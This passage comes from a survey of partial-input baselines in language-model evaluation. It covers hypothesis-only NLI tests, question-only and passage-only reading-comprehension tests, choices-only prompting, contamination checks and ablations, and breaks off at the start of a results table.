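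Gururangan and colleagues then used the classifier to split the test sets into an easy subset of items it got right and a hard subset of items it got wrong. Three well-known NLI models, which had access to both sentences, did much worse on the hard subset.

| Full-input model | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI matched, all | MultiNLI matched, easy | MultiNLI matched, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
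| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the field had overestimated the success of its NLI models. The gap of 20 to 30 points does not measure how much of a model's score comes from cues, because the hard subset consists of items the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong, and some of those can be hard for any model.

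Wrong labels are one such reason. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 hypothetical items are mislabelled, and that a hypothesis-only classifier picks the true label two thirds of the time and divides its mistakes evenly between the other two labels. It then agrees with the official label on 6,333 of the 9,500 correctly labelled items but only 83 of the 500 mislabelled ones, which leaves 3,584 items in the hard subset. Of these, 11.6% are mislabelled, compared with 1.3% of the easy subset. A perfect reader who used no cues would therefore score 98.7% on the easy items and 88.4% on the hard ones. Debatable items can have a similar effect. Sugawara and colleagues checked reading-comprehension questions by hand and also found more faulty ones among the hard questions, which were chosen in a similar way.

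The easy subset is mixed as well. If the classifier "knows" the label of a share k of the SNLI items and guesses among three labels for the rest, then

k + (1 − k)/3 = 0.67, so k ≈ 0.5.

On this crude assumption, about a quarter of the easy items are lucky guesses that need not contain a cue.

A model that relied only on the same cues as the classifier would get every hard item wrong. All three models got about 70% of the hard SNLI items right, so they must have used other information in the input, although this does not show that they reasoned.

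### Questions without passages, passages without questions

Reading-comprehension inputs have two parts that can be withheld, the passage and the question. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tried withholding each on five benchmarks. Many reading-comprehension models work by selecting a place in the passage and cannot run without one, so Kaushik and Lipton replaced the withheld part instead of deleting it. For a passage-only test, they gave each passage a random question but kept its original answer. For a question-only test, they gave each question a random passage. If the model had to choose its answer from the passage, they used a passage of random words with the possible answers inserted at random positions.

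The table shows some of the results. In the Children's Book Test, the model reads 20 sentences from a story and chooses one of ten options to fill a gap in the next sentence. In the CNN and Who-did-What datasets, it fills in a missing name in news text. The "memory network" and "gated reader" are neural networks of the time, and QANet was then among the best systems on SQuAD.

| Dataset | Model | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
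|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, verbs | memory network | 52.5% | 55.7% | 36.0% |
| Children's Book Test, prepositions | memory network | 55.2% | 56.9% | 30.1% |
| Children's Book Test, names | memory network | 35.0% | 29.1% | 24.1% |
| Children's Book Test, names | gated reader | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| CNN | gated reader | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| Who-did-What | gated reader | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
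| SQuAD (F1) | QANet | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

The memory network was slightly better at filling in missing verbs and prepositions without the story than with it. This is not very surprising, because the sentence around a gap often determines which preposition fits. The cue is ordinary grammar, and the mistake is presenting such gaps as a test of reading a story.

A small gap between full-input and partial-input scores can mean that the full-input model is bad at using the passage. For names, the story adds 24 points to the gated reader's score but only six to the memory network's. On one task in bAbI, a set of 20 artificial tasks with a vocabulary of about 150 words, the memory network scored 60% with random questions and 39% with the right ones, so the full-input network had evidently failed to learn the task. Kaushik and Lipton stress that passage-only models exceeded 50% on 14 of the 20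 tasks, but some of those tasks consist of yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives about 50%.

In Who-did-What, a model that never received the right question still chose the right person more than half the time, from an average of 3.5 options. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that the model had memorised facts about particular people, since this dataset keeps real names. Scores fell much further on CNN, which replaces names with numbered markers. Kaushik and Lipton judged CNN the best designed of the fill-in-the-gap datasets they tested, but Chen and colleagues had found that some CNN items could be answered just by matching the words around the gap. Matching words requires both the question and the passage, so neither partial-input test can detect it.

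Of all the datasets, SQuAD was the hardest to answer from part of the input. QANet's F1 score fell from 79.1 to 14.8 without the right question and to 4.0 without the right passage, and Kaushik and Lipton called the dataset unusually well designed. The 14.8 is good evidence that a passage alone seldom gives the answer away, as one would expect when workers write several questions about each paragraph. The 4.0 is harder to interpret. Without the right passage, QANet gave exactly the right answer to only 0.6% of the questions. If the made-up passage contained the answers to one paragraph's questions, usually about five, picking one of them at random would be right far more often. QANet apparently could not find the planted answers among the random words, so the test provides little evidence about whether the questions contain cues.

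A later test had the opposite problem. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* used SQuAD 2.0, a version in which some questions have no answer. It paired each question with a random real passage and inserted the correct answer somewhere in it. DeBERTa, a language model from the early 2020s, scored 98.5 with these passages, compared with 89.6 with the proper ones. On NewsQA, a dataset of questions about news articles, it scored 96.8 instead of 66.0. The paper attributes the high scores to the model's background knowledge and its sense of grammar. A simpler explanation is that the model could find the answer by looking for the phrase that did not fit the rest of the passage. If so, inserting the answer created the cue. The two studies put the question-only score on versions of the same benchmark at 4 and 98.5, and neither figure is a reliable measure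 of cues in SQuAD's questions.

### Why a low score is weak evidence

A classifier trained on only one part of the input can miss a cue that is spread over both parts, even if the classifier is powerful and has plenty of training data. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this with two artificial datasets. For the first, they copied every SNLI item three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the label word ("Entailment", "Neutral" or "Contradiction"). Each hypothesis therefore appears with all three labels, so a hypothesis-only model can do no better than chance, while a model given the full input can get the label from the premise.

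A premise-only baseline would expose that trick at once. For the second dataset, Feng and colleagues therefore hid the label in a pair of code words. They added one of the words A, C or E to the premise and one of the words B, D or F to the hypothesis. The combination determines the label:

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in the premise** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
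| **C in the premise** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **E in the premise** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label exactly once. If the nine combinations are equally frequent,

P(entailment | A) = P(entailment | B) = 1/3, but P(entailment | A and B) = 1,

and the same holds for the other words and labels. Neither the premise's code word nor the hypothesis's code word reveals anything by itself, so no partial-input model can profit from them, however good it is. A full-input model only has to memorise nine combinations to get a perfect score.

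Nobody hides code words in a real benchmark, so Feng and colleagues also looked for a cue of this kind in the original SNLI. They trained a classifier based on BERT on the hypotheses alone and got 70.1% of the test items right. Then they trained another that also received a single word from the premise, its last noun. Accuracy rose to 74.6%. The first classifier had failed on

100 − 70.1 = 29.9% of the items,

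and the extra noun brought a gain of

74.6 − 70.1 = 4.5 points.

Feng and colleagues report that adding the noun lets the classifier solve 15% of the hard examples (4.5/29.9 ≈ 0.15). This is a net figure, so if the second classifier also missed some items that the first had got right, it must have solved more than 15% of the hard ones. The classifier that received both sentences in full reached 88.3%, so adding one noun closes about a quarter of the gap between the hypothesis-only and full-input scores.

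One of the newly solved items has the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and a premise about a boy smiling at the camera. The word "camera" does not contradict crying, but in the training data, children in front of a camera usually smile, and examples that pair "camera" with crying tend to be contradictions. Feng and colleagues consider the noun useless to a human reader, so they count the whole gain as spurious. That may be a little strict, because a person who had to bet would also guess that a child facing a camera is smiling. Either way, the classifier answered without knowing that the boy was smiling, and a hypothesis-only test could not have revealed this shortcut.

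Researchers still draw strong conclusions from low scores. *SEA-NLI* (2026) introduces an NLI dataset about Southeast Asian cultures and reports a hypothesis-only test of two instruction-tuned language models with 27 billion parameters each. Their F1 scores fell from 77–88% with both sentences to 21–29% with the hypothesis alone. Because this is below the 33.3% expected from random guessing, the paper concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts and requires reasoning over both sentences. But a model can also score below 33.3% by defaulting to "neutral", a sensible answer when there is no premise. If the three labels are equally common and the model always answers "neutral", its F1 score is 50% for that label and 0% for the other two, or about 17% on average. A model can learn the cues in a dataset's hypotheses only by training on them, so a test with prompted models can't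 rule those cues out. Even a properly trained hypothesis-only baseline could not rule out cues that involve both sentences, as the code words show.

### Why a high score does not settle what the full model does

A high partial-input score comes from a different model than the full-input model being evaluated, so Srikanth and Rudinger tested the full-input model directly, using the rewritten premises described earlier.

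Srikanth and Rudinger's test set has 600 examples. Half come from SNLI, with 50 for each of the six possible changes of label. The other half come from a related task called defeasible inference, in which a model decides whether new information makes a hypothesis more or less likely. In one of these items, the audience at a concert sits in the dark, and the hypothesis is that the concert takes place at night. The new information, that blackout curtains cover the windows, weakens this hypothesis because it offers another reason for the darkness. They changed the hypothesis to say that the concert takes place during the day, which the same information strengthens. One of them made the edits and the other labelled the results without knowing the intended answer. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.78 for the SNLI items and 0.76 for the others.

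They edited only items already classified correctly by either a RoBERTa model given just part of the input or a classifier that counted words and short phrases in the full input. On the edited items, the word-counting classifier's accuracy was only 16% for SNLI and 24.3% for defeasible inference. Both figures are well below chance, which confirms that the surface cues now pointed to the wrong label. The full-input RoBERTa model averaged 73% on the edited SNLI items and about 75% on the defeasible inference items.

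The same model scored 91% on the ordinary SNLI test set, 18 points higher than on the edited items. Debatable labels may explain some of the gap, and reliance on cues is a plausible cause of the rest. Its lowest accuracy, 42% on items whose label changed from neutral to entailment, comes from 50 examples and has a 95% interval of roughly 28 to 57%. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that partial-input baselines are "agnostic warning signs", which show only that a full-input model might be ignoring the premise.

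*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* replaces handwritten premises, which are slow to produce, with randomly swapped ones. The researchers took items that a model had labelled as entailment or contradiction, replaced each premise with one from another item, and counted how often the model changed its answer. The right label for an unrelated premise is nearly always "neutral", and a check of 50 pairs per dataset confirmed this for MultiNLI and RTE. The researchers excluded SNLI because only 70% of its swapped pairs were neutral, as many captions mention a man, a woman or a boy who could be the same person.

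When the premise was swapped for an unrelated one, models trained on RTE changed their answer in 97 to 100% of cases, but models trained on MultiNLI did so in only 47 to 82%. DeBERTa had 91.3% accuracy on MultiNLI, yet it kept its answer in almost a third of cases. The MultiNLI result is much less reassuring than the one for SNLI, and it fits the hypothesis-only scores, which were up to 26 points above the majority class for MultiNLI and at most about 10 for RTE. The study also cites reading comprehension as an area where models use the full input even though partial-input scores are high. This evidence is weak because the question-only scores came from the passages with planted answers. The swap is also an easy test to pass, since a model that only checks whether the two sentences share words can detect an unrelated premise.

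GPT-3, a language model that can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, became less attentive as it was given more examples. Its accuracy on MultiNLI rose from 53.7% without examples to 77.4% with nine, while the share of changed answers fell from 93% to 62%, a decline that accuracy alone would not have revealed. The researchers suggest that GPT-3 may have seen the benchmark before and memorised labels.

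A more recent case shows that the choice of baseline can still change how a score is interpreted. ContractNLI pairs every contract with the same 17 hypotheses, so a hypothesis-only test needs no neural network. *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a lookup table that predicts the label from the identity of the hypothesis, without reading the contract. It was right 65.9% of the time, compared with 46.3% for the majority class. GPT-5.2, released in late 2025, reached 80.8%, which is 34.5 points above the majority class but only 14.9 points above the lookup table.

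The table is a fairer comparison for some models than for others. A small model that Nayakanti and colleagues trained on ContractNLI labels rose from 74.7% to 89.6%, and it could have learned the usual answer to each question during training. GPT-5.2 was not trained on those labels for the experiment, so unless its earlier training had included the dataset, it had to get its answers from the contract or from general knowledge of what contracts contain. Nayakanti and colleagues claim only that a score above the table's is consistent with use of the contract, and that it does not identify how a model uses the text.

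### Hypotheses written by language models

Researchers now often have language models write training and test data, and a partial-input baseline is a quick way to check that data. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) applied this baseline to hypotheses that GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B wrote from the SNLI instructions. They trained a separate BERT classifier on each model's hypotheses and, for comparison, on an equally large subset of SNLI, then tested each classifier on all four sources.

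| Trained on hypotheses from | Tested on SNLI | Tested on Llama 2 | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (people) | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama 2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

Hypotheses written by all three language models revealed their labels far more often than those written by people (the table's diagonal), and partly in the same ways (the rest of the table). A classifier trained only on human hypotheses correctly labeled 88% of GPT-4's hypotheses, compared with 72% of new human ones. GPT-4 seems to have used some of the crowd workers' formulas more consistently than the workers themselves. In the fuller 2025 version of the study, Proebsting and Poliak add that ten words were enough to correctly classify more than 60% of the hypotheses from each language model, while ten words from SNLI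 were barely more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

The hypothesis-only classifiers trained and tested on the same source also did suspiciously well compared with people. Proebsting and Poliak read 300 pairs from each source, with the premises, and agreed with 94.3% of the labels for GPT-4, 89.7% for Llama 2 and 83.7% for Mistral. The classifiers, which saw no premises, matched 96%, 91% and 86%. Each label in these datasets records the relation that the language model was told to produce, whether or not it succeeded. Llama 2 failed in 27% of the entailments checked, but those sentences probably still had the style of an entailment, which a classifier could recognise. A model can therefore be scored as correct for an answer that a careful reader would reject.

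These results come from unfiltered text by models from 2023, and a different procedure can give much weaker cues. *WANLI* (2022) describes a dataset of pairs in which GPT-3 wrote both the premise and the hypothesis by imitating groups of examples from MultiNLI. Its creators kept the half of the pairs that they estimated to be most difficult for an existing model. Crowd workers then revised a few pairs and labelled all of them, so the final labels did not depend on what GPT-3 had intended. With the labels balanced, a fastText classifier reached 41.6% accuracy from the hypotheses alone, compared with 49.6% on an equally large part of MultiNLI. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of these changes, so any of them could account for the difference.

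WANLI's premises also contain a cue to the label. A classifier given only the premises was right 42.9% of the time, slightly more often than one given only the hypotheses. In MultiNLI, every premise comes with one hypothesis for each label, so the premise alone can't predict the label. WANLI lost that safeguard because GPT-3 wrote a new premise for each pair. A researcher who ran only the usual hypothesis-only test would have missed the premise cue, which was the stronger of the two.

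## Asking a language model to answer without the question

Researchers trained most of the partial-input baselines described so far on the benchmark itself. A quicker test is to give a large language model part of an item and ask for the answer. For multiple-choice questions this is usually a choices-only test, where the model receives the answer options but not the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) gives an example in which a model received only the options oil, coal, trees and aluminium. Its reasoning was that trees were the only renewable resource, aluminium was the only metal, and an exam was more likely to ask about renewable resources. It correctly chose trees.

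A hypothesis-only classifier succeeds mainly because of patterns in its training examples, but a prompted model can also succeed for other reasons, each of which needs its own control.

| Why the model may be right | Possible control |
|---|---|
| The options contain a cue, for example one that differs in kind from the rest | Change the options so that the cue disappears, and see whether the answer changes |
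| The model knows facts that favour one option | Ask for those facts separately, or use facts too recent for the model to know |
| The model saw the item during training | Search the training text for the item, or write new items |
| The model guesses the missing question | Have it write down its guess, and compare this with the original |

How much each explanation matters depends on the purpose of the test. A model that reconstructs a science exam question and answers it has shown much of the knowledge the exam is meant to test. If a model did the same on a reading-comprehension test, it would not have needed the passage.

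Most choices-only research uses benchmarks that are neither reading comprehension nor NLI. ARC (school science), MMLU (57 subjects, mostly at college level) and SuperGPQA (graduate subjects) consist of exam-style questions without a passage. *HellaSwag* (2019) calls its task "commonsense natural language inference", but the model picks one of four endings for a text instead of judging entailment. Results on these benchmarks show how the method works but don't measure the cues in SNLI or SQuAD.

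### The first controls

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tested four openly available models, including Llama 2, on ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag, showing them the answer choices without the questions. Each prompt also contained 5 to 25 solved examples with their questions removed. The models beat the majority-class baseline in 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark. Llama 2 did best, with 58.5% accuracy on HellaSwag, about 33 points above the baseline.

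An algebra item in the study's slides gives an example of a cue. The question asks for all zeros of a polynomial, and the options are "1", "2", "2, 3" and "6". The correct answer, "2, 3", is the only option with two numbers.

To test for memorisation, Balepur and colleagues kept the question but replaced all four options with the correct answer, left them blank, or omitted them. A model could then find the right letter only by remembering it. Accuracy rose above the baseline only once, and only slightly. This is good evidence that the models had not memorised the letters. However, a model that remembered the wording of the right answer but not its letter would also fail this test, and it could still do well when it saw the options.

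In the second control, the model saw one option at a time and judged whether it was correct. If a model accepted *k* options including the right one, it scored 1/*k*, as if it had guessed among them. It scored 0 if it accepted only wrong options and 1/4 if it accepted none. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all four options together, so they must have gained something from comparing the options. On HellaSwag, two of the models did better with single options.

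Finally, the models wrote a question to fit the options and then answered it. On ARC and MMLU this worked about as well as choosing an option directly. Using a random question from the test set instead worked less well in 11 of 12 cases, which suggests that the invented questions contained useful information. Balepur and colleagues examined 43 ARC items on which Llama 2 had invented an answerable question and then chosen the right answer. In 18 of these (42%, 95% interval roughly 28 to 57%), the invented question had the same meaning as the original. Guessing the question therefore explains only some of the success, and other strategies must explain the rest.

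### Models that reason before they answer

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger repeated the choices-only test on 12 newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, which were among the strongest in 2025. They used 1,000 random items from each of ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. Every model answered with and without the question, and with and without step-by-step reasoning. They published a revised version of the study in July 2026.

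All models scored well above chance from the options alone. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, where guessing gives about 25%. Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 15 of the 36 model-benchmark combinations when models saw only the options, compared with 25 when they also saw the question (27 according to the paper's introduction). Longer reasoning added little to options-only accuracy.

The prompt told the models to use any strategy necessary, so these scores measure how well the models do when pushed to guess. But the scores did not depend heavily on the exact wording. GPT-5 Mini's score on ARC fell from 52.9% to 49.4% with a standard exam prompt, and to 48.5% with "I don't know" as an extra option.

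To find out how the models chose, one of the researchers read 180 reasoning traces, the text that a model writes before its answer. The traces came from three models' attempts at ARC and included both right and wrong answers. They contained five strategies:

- recalling facts about the options
- eliminating options that are false in themselves, such as a food chain in which spiders eat grass
- finding a pattern, such as three non-renewable resources and one renewable one
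- guessing the original question
- using a shallow cue, as when a model chose "1.5" because it was the "messiest" number

A second researcher labelled 20 of the traces independently and agreed on 93% of the labels. Shallow cues were associated with wrong answers on ARC (p = 0.002) but not on MMLU (p = 0.53). The paper also reports that traces which did not support their own answer predicted failure on ARC, but that result (p = 0.067) does not meet the paper's threshold of 0.05.

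When the models guessed a question and chose the right answer, the guess matched the original question in 83% of cases on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When they chose a wrong answer, the guess matched in only 9% of cases on ARC and 13% on MMLU. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger conclude that a model's success when it sees only the answer choices does not always indicate a flaw in the data. Balepur and colleagues later built the BenchMarker tool to separate success that indicates a flaw from success that does not.

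### How far reasoning traces can be trusted

This conclusion depends on whether the traces describe how the models really chose, which the researchers checked in three ways. First, models mostly kept the same answer when they were allowed to reason. Second, GPT-5 could tell from a trace which option the model had chosen more than 90% of the time. Third, the researchers altered the options of 42 ARC items, for example by duplicating the right answer or inserting "banana" into a list of scientific purposes. The models always either changed their answer or mentioned the alteration.

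The first two checks show that the reasoning fits the answer, but a justification invented afterwards could fit it too. The third is more informative, but a trace that mentions a banana may still omit a slight bias toward longer options. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger treat the traces only as "soft evidence".

The contrast between 83% and 9% has a similar weakness. Suppose a model picks "trees" because it is the odd one out, and then generates a question to which "trees" is the answer. That question will probably match the original if "trees" is correct, and is very unlikely to match if it isn't. The same contrast would therefore appear even if guessing the question played no part in the choice.

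Changing the item is a better test of whether the explanation in a model's trace is right. One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine, and its trace gave the reason that the engine was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, also a correct answer, the model switched to the glass bottle. This result supports the trace's explanation, but only for a single item.

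### Training on the options alone

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that the problem lies in the multiple-choice format itself. A benchmark is supposed to test whether a model can produce a correct answer, but multiple choice only requires it to tell one correct answer from several wrong ones. To show how easy this can be, they trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the correct option without the question. They used each benchmark's training set if it had one. Otherwise, they trained on half of the test set and tested on the other half.

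| Benchmark | Random guessing | Trained on options only | Share "known" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA, version 2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

The last column corrects for lucky guesses, using the same crude assumption as for the easy SNLI items. For MMLU, this gives (39 − 25)/(100 − 25) ≈ 19%. By this measure, a model can answer about a fifth of MMLU but most of HellaSwag from the options alone.

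The same model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when prompted with the options, compared with 41% after training. The evidence that prompting misses cues is even clearer on GoldenSwag, a corrected subset of HellaSwag. Prompted models do worse on it without the question, but the trained classifier did better on it than on HellaSwag.

The classifier can also use knowledge from its pretraining. TruthfulQA pairs a true answer with a common misconception, and a model that recognises the misconception doesn't need the question. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) excluded this knowledge by giving a simple classifier only six surface features of each answer, such as its length and the number of negations. This classifier was still right 68.9% of the time. Part of the 83% must therefore be available from the form of the answers, while the rest could come from knowledge or subtler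 cues.

These results show what the answer options reveal, but a model that also sees the question may not use that information. Balepur and Rudinger built a set of 820 commonsense questions to test for such reliance in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*. Chandak and colleagues cite their work as a reason not to assume it, and Srikanth and Rudinger urged the same caution for NLI.

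Chandak and colleagues propose removing the answer options. In their method, answer matching, the model writes its own answer and a second model decides whether it means the same as the official one. They tested the method on mathematics problems that a program can grade exactly. Agreement with the exact grades, measured by a statistic similar to kappa, was 0.97 for answer matching with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.26 for a multiple-choice version of the same problems.

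The 0.26 doesn't measure cues, because the answer options help even a model that uses no shortcut. If the model's calculation gives a result that isn't among the options, it must contain a mistake, and Chandak and colleagues observed that models often try again when this happens. When they removed the options from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy fell by more than 20 points, presumably in part because models could no longer check their results against the options.

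Answer matching also requires questions that have a single answer and make sense without options. Keeping only such questions removed more than half of the data and shifted the mix of subjects toward science and engineering. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool the grader with vague or multiple answers. For reading comprehension, answer matching would remove only the cues in the options. SQuAD has no options, and a model can still answer a "when" question by finding the only date in the passage.

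### HellaSwag without the beginning

HellaSwag is an extreme case because its correct endings come from existing texts, while an early language model, the original GPT, wrote the wrong ones. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check all 10,042 validation items, with human labels for a subsample. Gemini found language errors in 24.1% of the correct endings and in 68.6% of the sets of wrong endings. In 85.1% of the items, at least one wrong ending was utterly implausible, such as one that recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats".

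Chizhov and colleagues then deleted the beginning of each text or replaced it with meaningless Latin filler. About 68% of the models' predictions stayed the same. High agreement partly follows from the models' accuracy in both conditions, so it doesn't by itself show that they mostly ignored the beginning. For example, Qwen 2.5, with 32 billion parameters, got 92% right with the beginning and 70% without it. At least 92 + 70 − 100 = 62% of its answers therefore had to be right both times, compared with an observed agreement of 70%.

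The beginning raised this model's accuracy by 22 points, so the model evidently used it. The test still shows that HellaSwag is a poor measure of commonsense reasoning, since choosing the best-written ending is enough to reach 70% accuracy. Chizhov and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark rather than to contamination. The errors in the wrong endings support their explanation, but these errors don't rule out some memorisation as well.

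The result also depends on how the researchers obtain the model's answer. OLMo 2, another model with 32 billion parameters, kept 74% of its answers when they took the ending it assigned the highest probability, but only 50% when they showed it all four endings and prompted it to choose one.

### Training on the test set as a diagnosis

A prompted test mixes prior knowledge with cues, and so does a trained classifier. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set" to Expose Exploitable Non-Visual Shortcuts*, separate the two by using the same model both ways. They work with benchmarks of questions about images and videos, which are neither reading comprehension nor NLI, and withhold the visual part. The procedure has three steps:

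1. Split the test set into five parts, train a language model on the text and answers of four, and score it on the fifth.
2. Repeat this until every part has served as the test once, and average the scores.
3. Subtract the score of the same model without any training.

The difference estimates how much the model can learn from the regularities of the test set, beyond what it already knew.

On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning whose questions follow templates, training raised the score from 24.7 to 42.7. One pattern a model can learn is that more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, training lowered the score by 0.7 points, although GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. Success on MMMU therefore seems to come mainly from knowledge. Before training, scores on the MMStar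 benchmark and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench were almost the same, so a prompted test alone would not have distinguished them, but training added only 5.4 points on MMStar, compared with 13.6 on that part of VSI-Bench.

Small differences deserve little weight, since the MMMU figure becomes +5.4 when measured by accuracy instead of the probability of the right option. A small test set may also contain too few examples for the model to learn a cue. The procedure does not require images, so researchers could apply it to reading comprehension. They would have to keep all questions about a passage in the same part, because a model could otherwise learn facts about the passage from its other questions.

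### Has the model seen the test?

Contamination is another possible explanation for any success with missing input. Most developers don't publish their training data, so researchers often search the web for test items instead, as Balepur and colleagues did with BenchMarker. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) searched for 513 MMLU questions and classified 13.8% as contaminated. It estimates that removing such items would lower accuracy in science and engineering by about 5.4 points. However, the paper calculates this figure by multiplying accuracy, the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4, so it assumes the size of the effect instead of measuring it.

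If the training text is available, a program can search it directly. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) cuts a benchmark entry into overlapping 50-character strings and counts how many appear in a large collection of web text. An entry is "clean" if fewer than 20% of its strings appear there and "suspicious" if 20% to 80% do. For reading comprehension, the program checks the passage, which makes the result hard to interpret. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, a common source of training data, so a model may well have been trained on a passage but not on its questions.

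*SARA*, a dataset about whether conclusions follow from tax law, is closer to NLI. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) estimates contamination at about 90% for Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 94.9%, and about 30% for GPT-4.1, which scored 85.7%. Gemini 3 Pro is also newer, so its higher score could come from memorization, greater ability, or both. When the models only translated each case into a logic program and software drew the conclusion, Gemini 3 Pro scored 86.8% and Claude Sonnet 4, which had low estimated contamination, scored 83.8%.

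Other methods look for signs of memorisation in a model's output or probabilities, and some of these work poorly on reasoning models. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) trained a model on test items and then continued with reinforcement learning. After the longest run, three of the detectors scored between 47% and 55% on average, where 50% is chance. A negative result from such a detector is weak evidence that a model was not trained on the test items.

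### Passage questions without the passage

Some recent reading-comprehension studies build these controls into their design. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, took six benchmarks with Wikipedia passages, including SQuAD and the yes-or-no benchmark BoolQ. They replaced the passages with other versions from Wikipedia's edit history that still contained the answer. Each of their eight models first answered without the passage, and they excluded every question it got right. They chose models with public training data so that they could search it for the edited passages. For each benchmark, at most 8.7% of the edited passages appeared there word for word.

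Accuracy tended to fall as the passages became less similar to the version in the training data. On BoolQ, one 7-billion-parameter model got 71.1% right in the most similar group and 12.5% in the least similar. People's accuracy did not consistently decline, so the edits probably did not make the passages harder to understand. Familiarity with a passage thus seems to help these models even on questions they could not answer without reading it.

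The 12.5% score is well below the 50% that random guessing would give, and the exclusion rule may be partly responsible. If a model tends to answer "yes" without a passage, the rule removes questions whose answer is "yes" and leaves mostly those whose answer is "no". A model that still leans toward "yes" will then do worse than chance. This would lower the scores in general, but would not by itself explain why they fall with similarity.

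New passages make it less likely that a model can answer from prior knowledge. *OKBench* (2025) automatically generates multiple-choice questions from recent news articles. People got only 10% right before reading the article, and everyone chose the official answer afterwards. People therefore need the article, but a model trained on many such questions might still find cues in the options that people overlook. The benefit of new passages also disappears once newer models have trained on the same news.

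A low score without the text can be uninformative too. *SpecRead* (2026) tests whether models understand hardware specifications. On 60 questions, a model with 3 billion parameters got 36.7% right with the specification and 5.0% without it. Two of the four question types are impossible without the specification, because one asks about a contradiction planted in it and the other asks whether a circuit design matches it. The paper therefore draws no conclusion about contamination from those two types. The model's three correct answers without the specification all came from a single type, which had 10 questions. A larger model might score higher without the specification because it remembers more.

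*Masking in Multi-hop QA* (2025) removes only one document from questions that require facts from several. It also asks the model separately for the missing fact, to test whether the model can supply it from memory. When the model could not, accuracy in one setting fell from 26.0% to 20.8% on two-step questions and from 29.7% to 28.8% on four-step questions. Most of the correct answers evidently did not depend on the complete chain of facts. A shortcut could explain this, for example if the remaining documents mention only one plausible answer, but memory of the missing fact could not.

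## Removing words, word order or reasoning steps

Withholding a whole question or passage tests whether a model needs that part of the input. An ablation is a finer version of this test. The researcher picks an ability that a benchmark should require and removes only the information that ability depends on. For example, shuffling the words of a sentence destroys most of its grammar. If a model still answers correctly, the item evidently did not require grammar.

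Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, express this logic as a rule. Let f be a model, x an item with the official answer y, and σ the operation that removes what a skill needs. If

f(x) = y and f(σ(x)) = y,

then the item can be solved without the skill. A single model is enough to show this, because one solution without the skill proves that such a solution exists. A failure proves much less, since another model might have succeeded. The rule also needs an allowance for luck: a model that guesses among four options will get a quarter of unsolvable items right.

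Researchers can either remove information from the text or restrict the model, for example by making it process each paragraph separately. Schlegel and colleagues count both methods as partial-input baselines in their survey.

### Twelve skills and ten datasets

Sugawara and colleagues paired each of 12 skills with an ablation and tested BERT on ten datasets. They trained it on normal text and altered only the test items, except when replacing the vocabulary, which they did in the training text too. The table shows scores on SQuAD, on HotpotQA, whose questions are meant to require two passages, and on RACE, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions. The last column gives the share of its original score that BERT kept, averaged over all ten datasets.

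| Skill | Ablation | SQuAD (F1) | HotpotQA (F1) | RACE (accuracy) | Score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | Original text | 91.5 | 63.6 | 68.8% | 100% |
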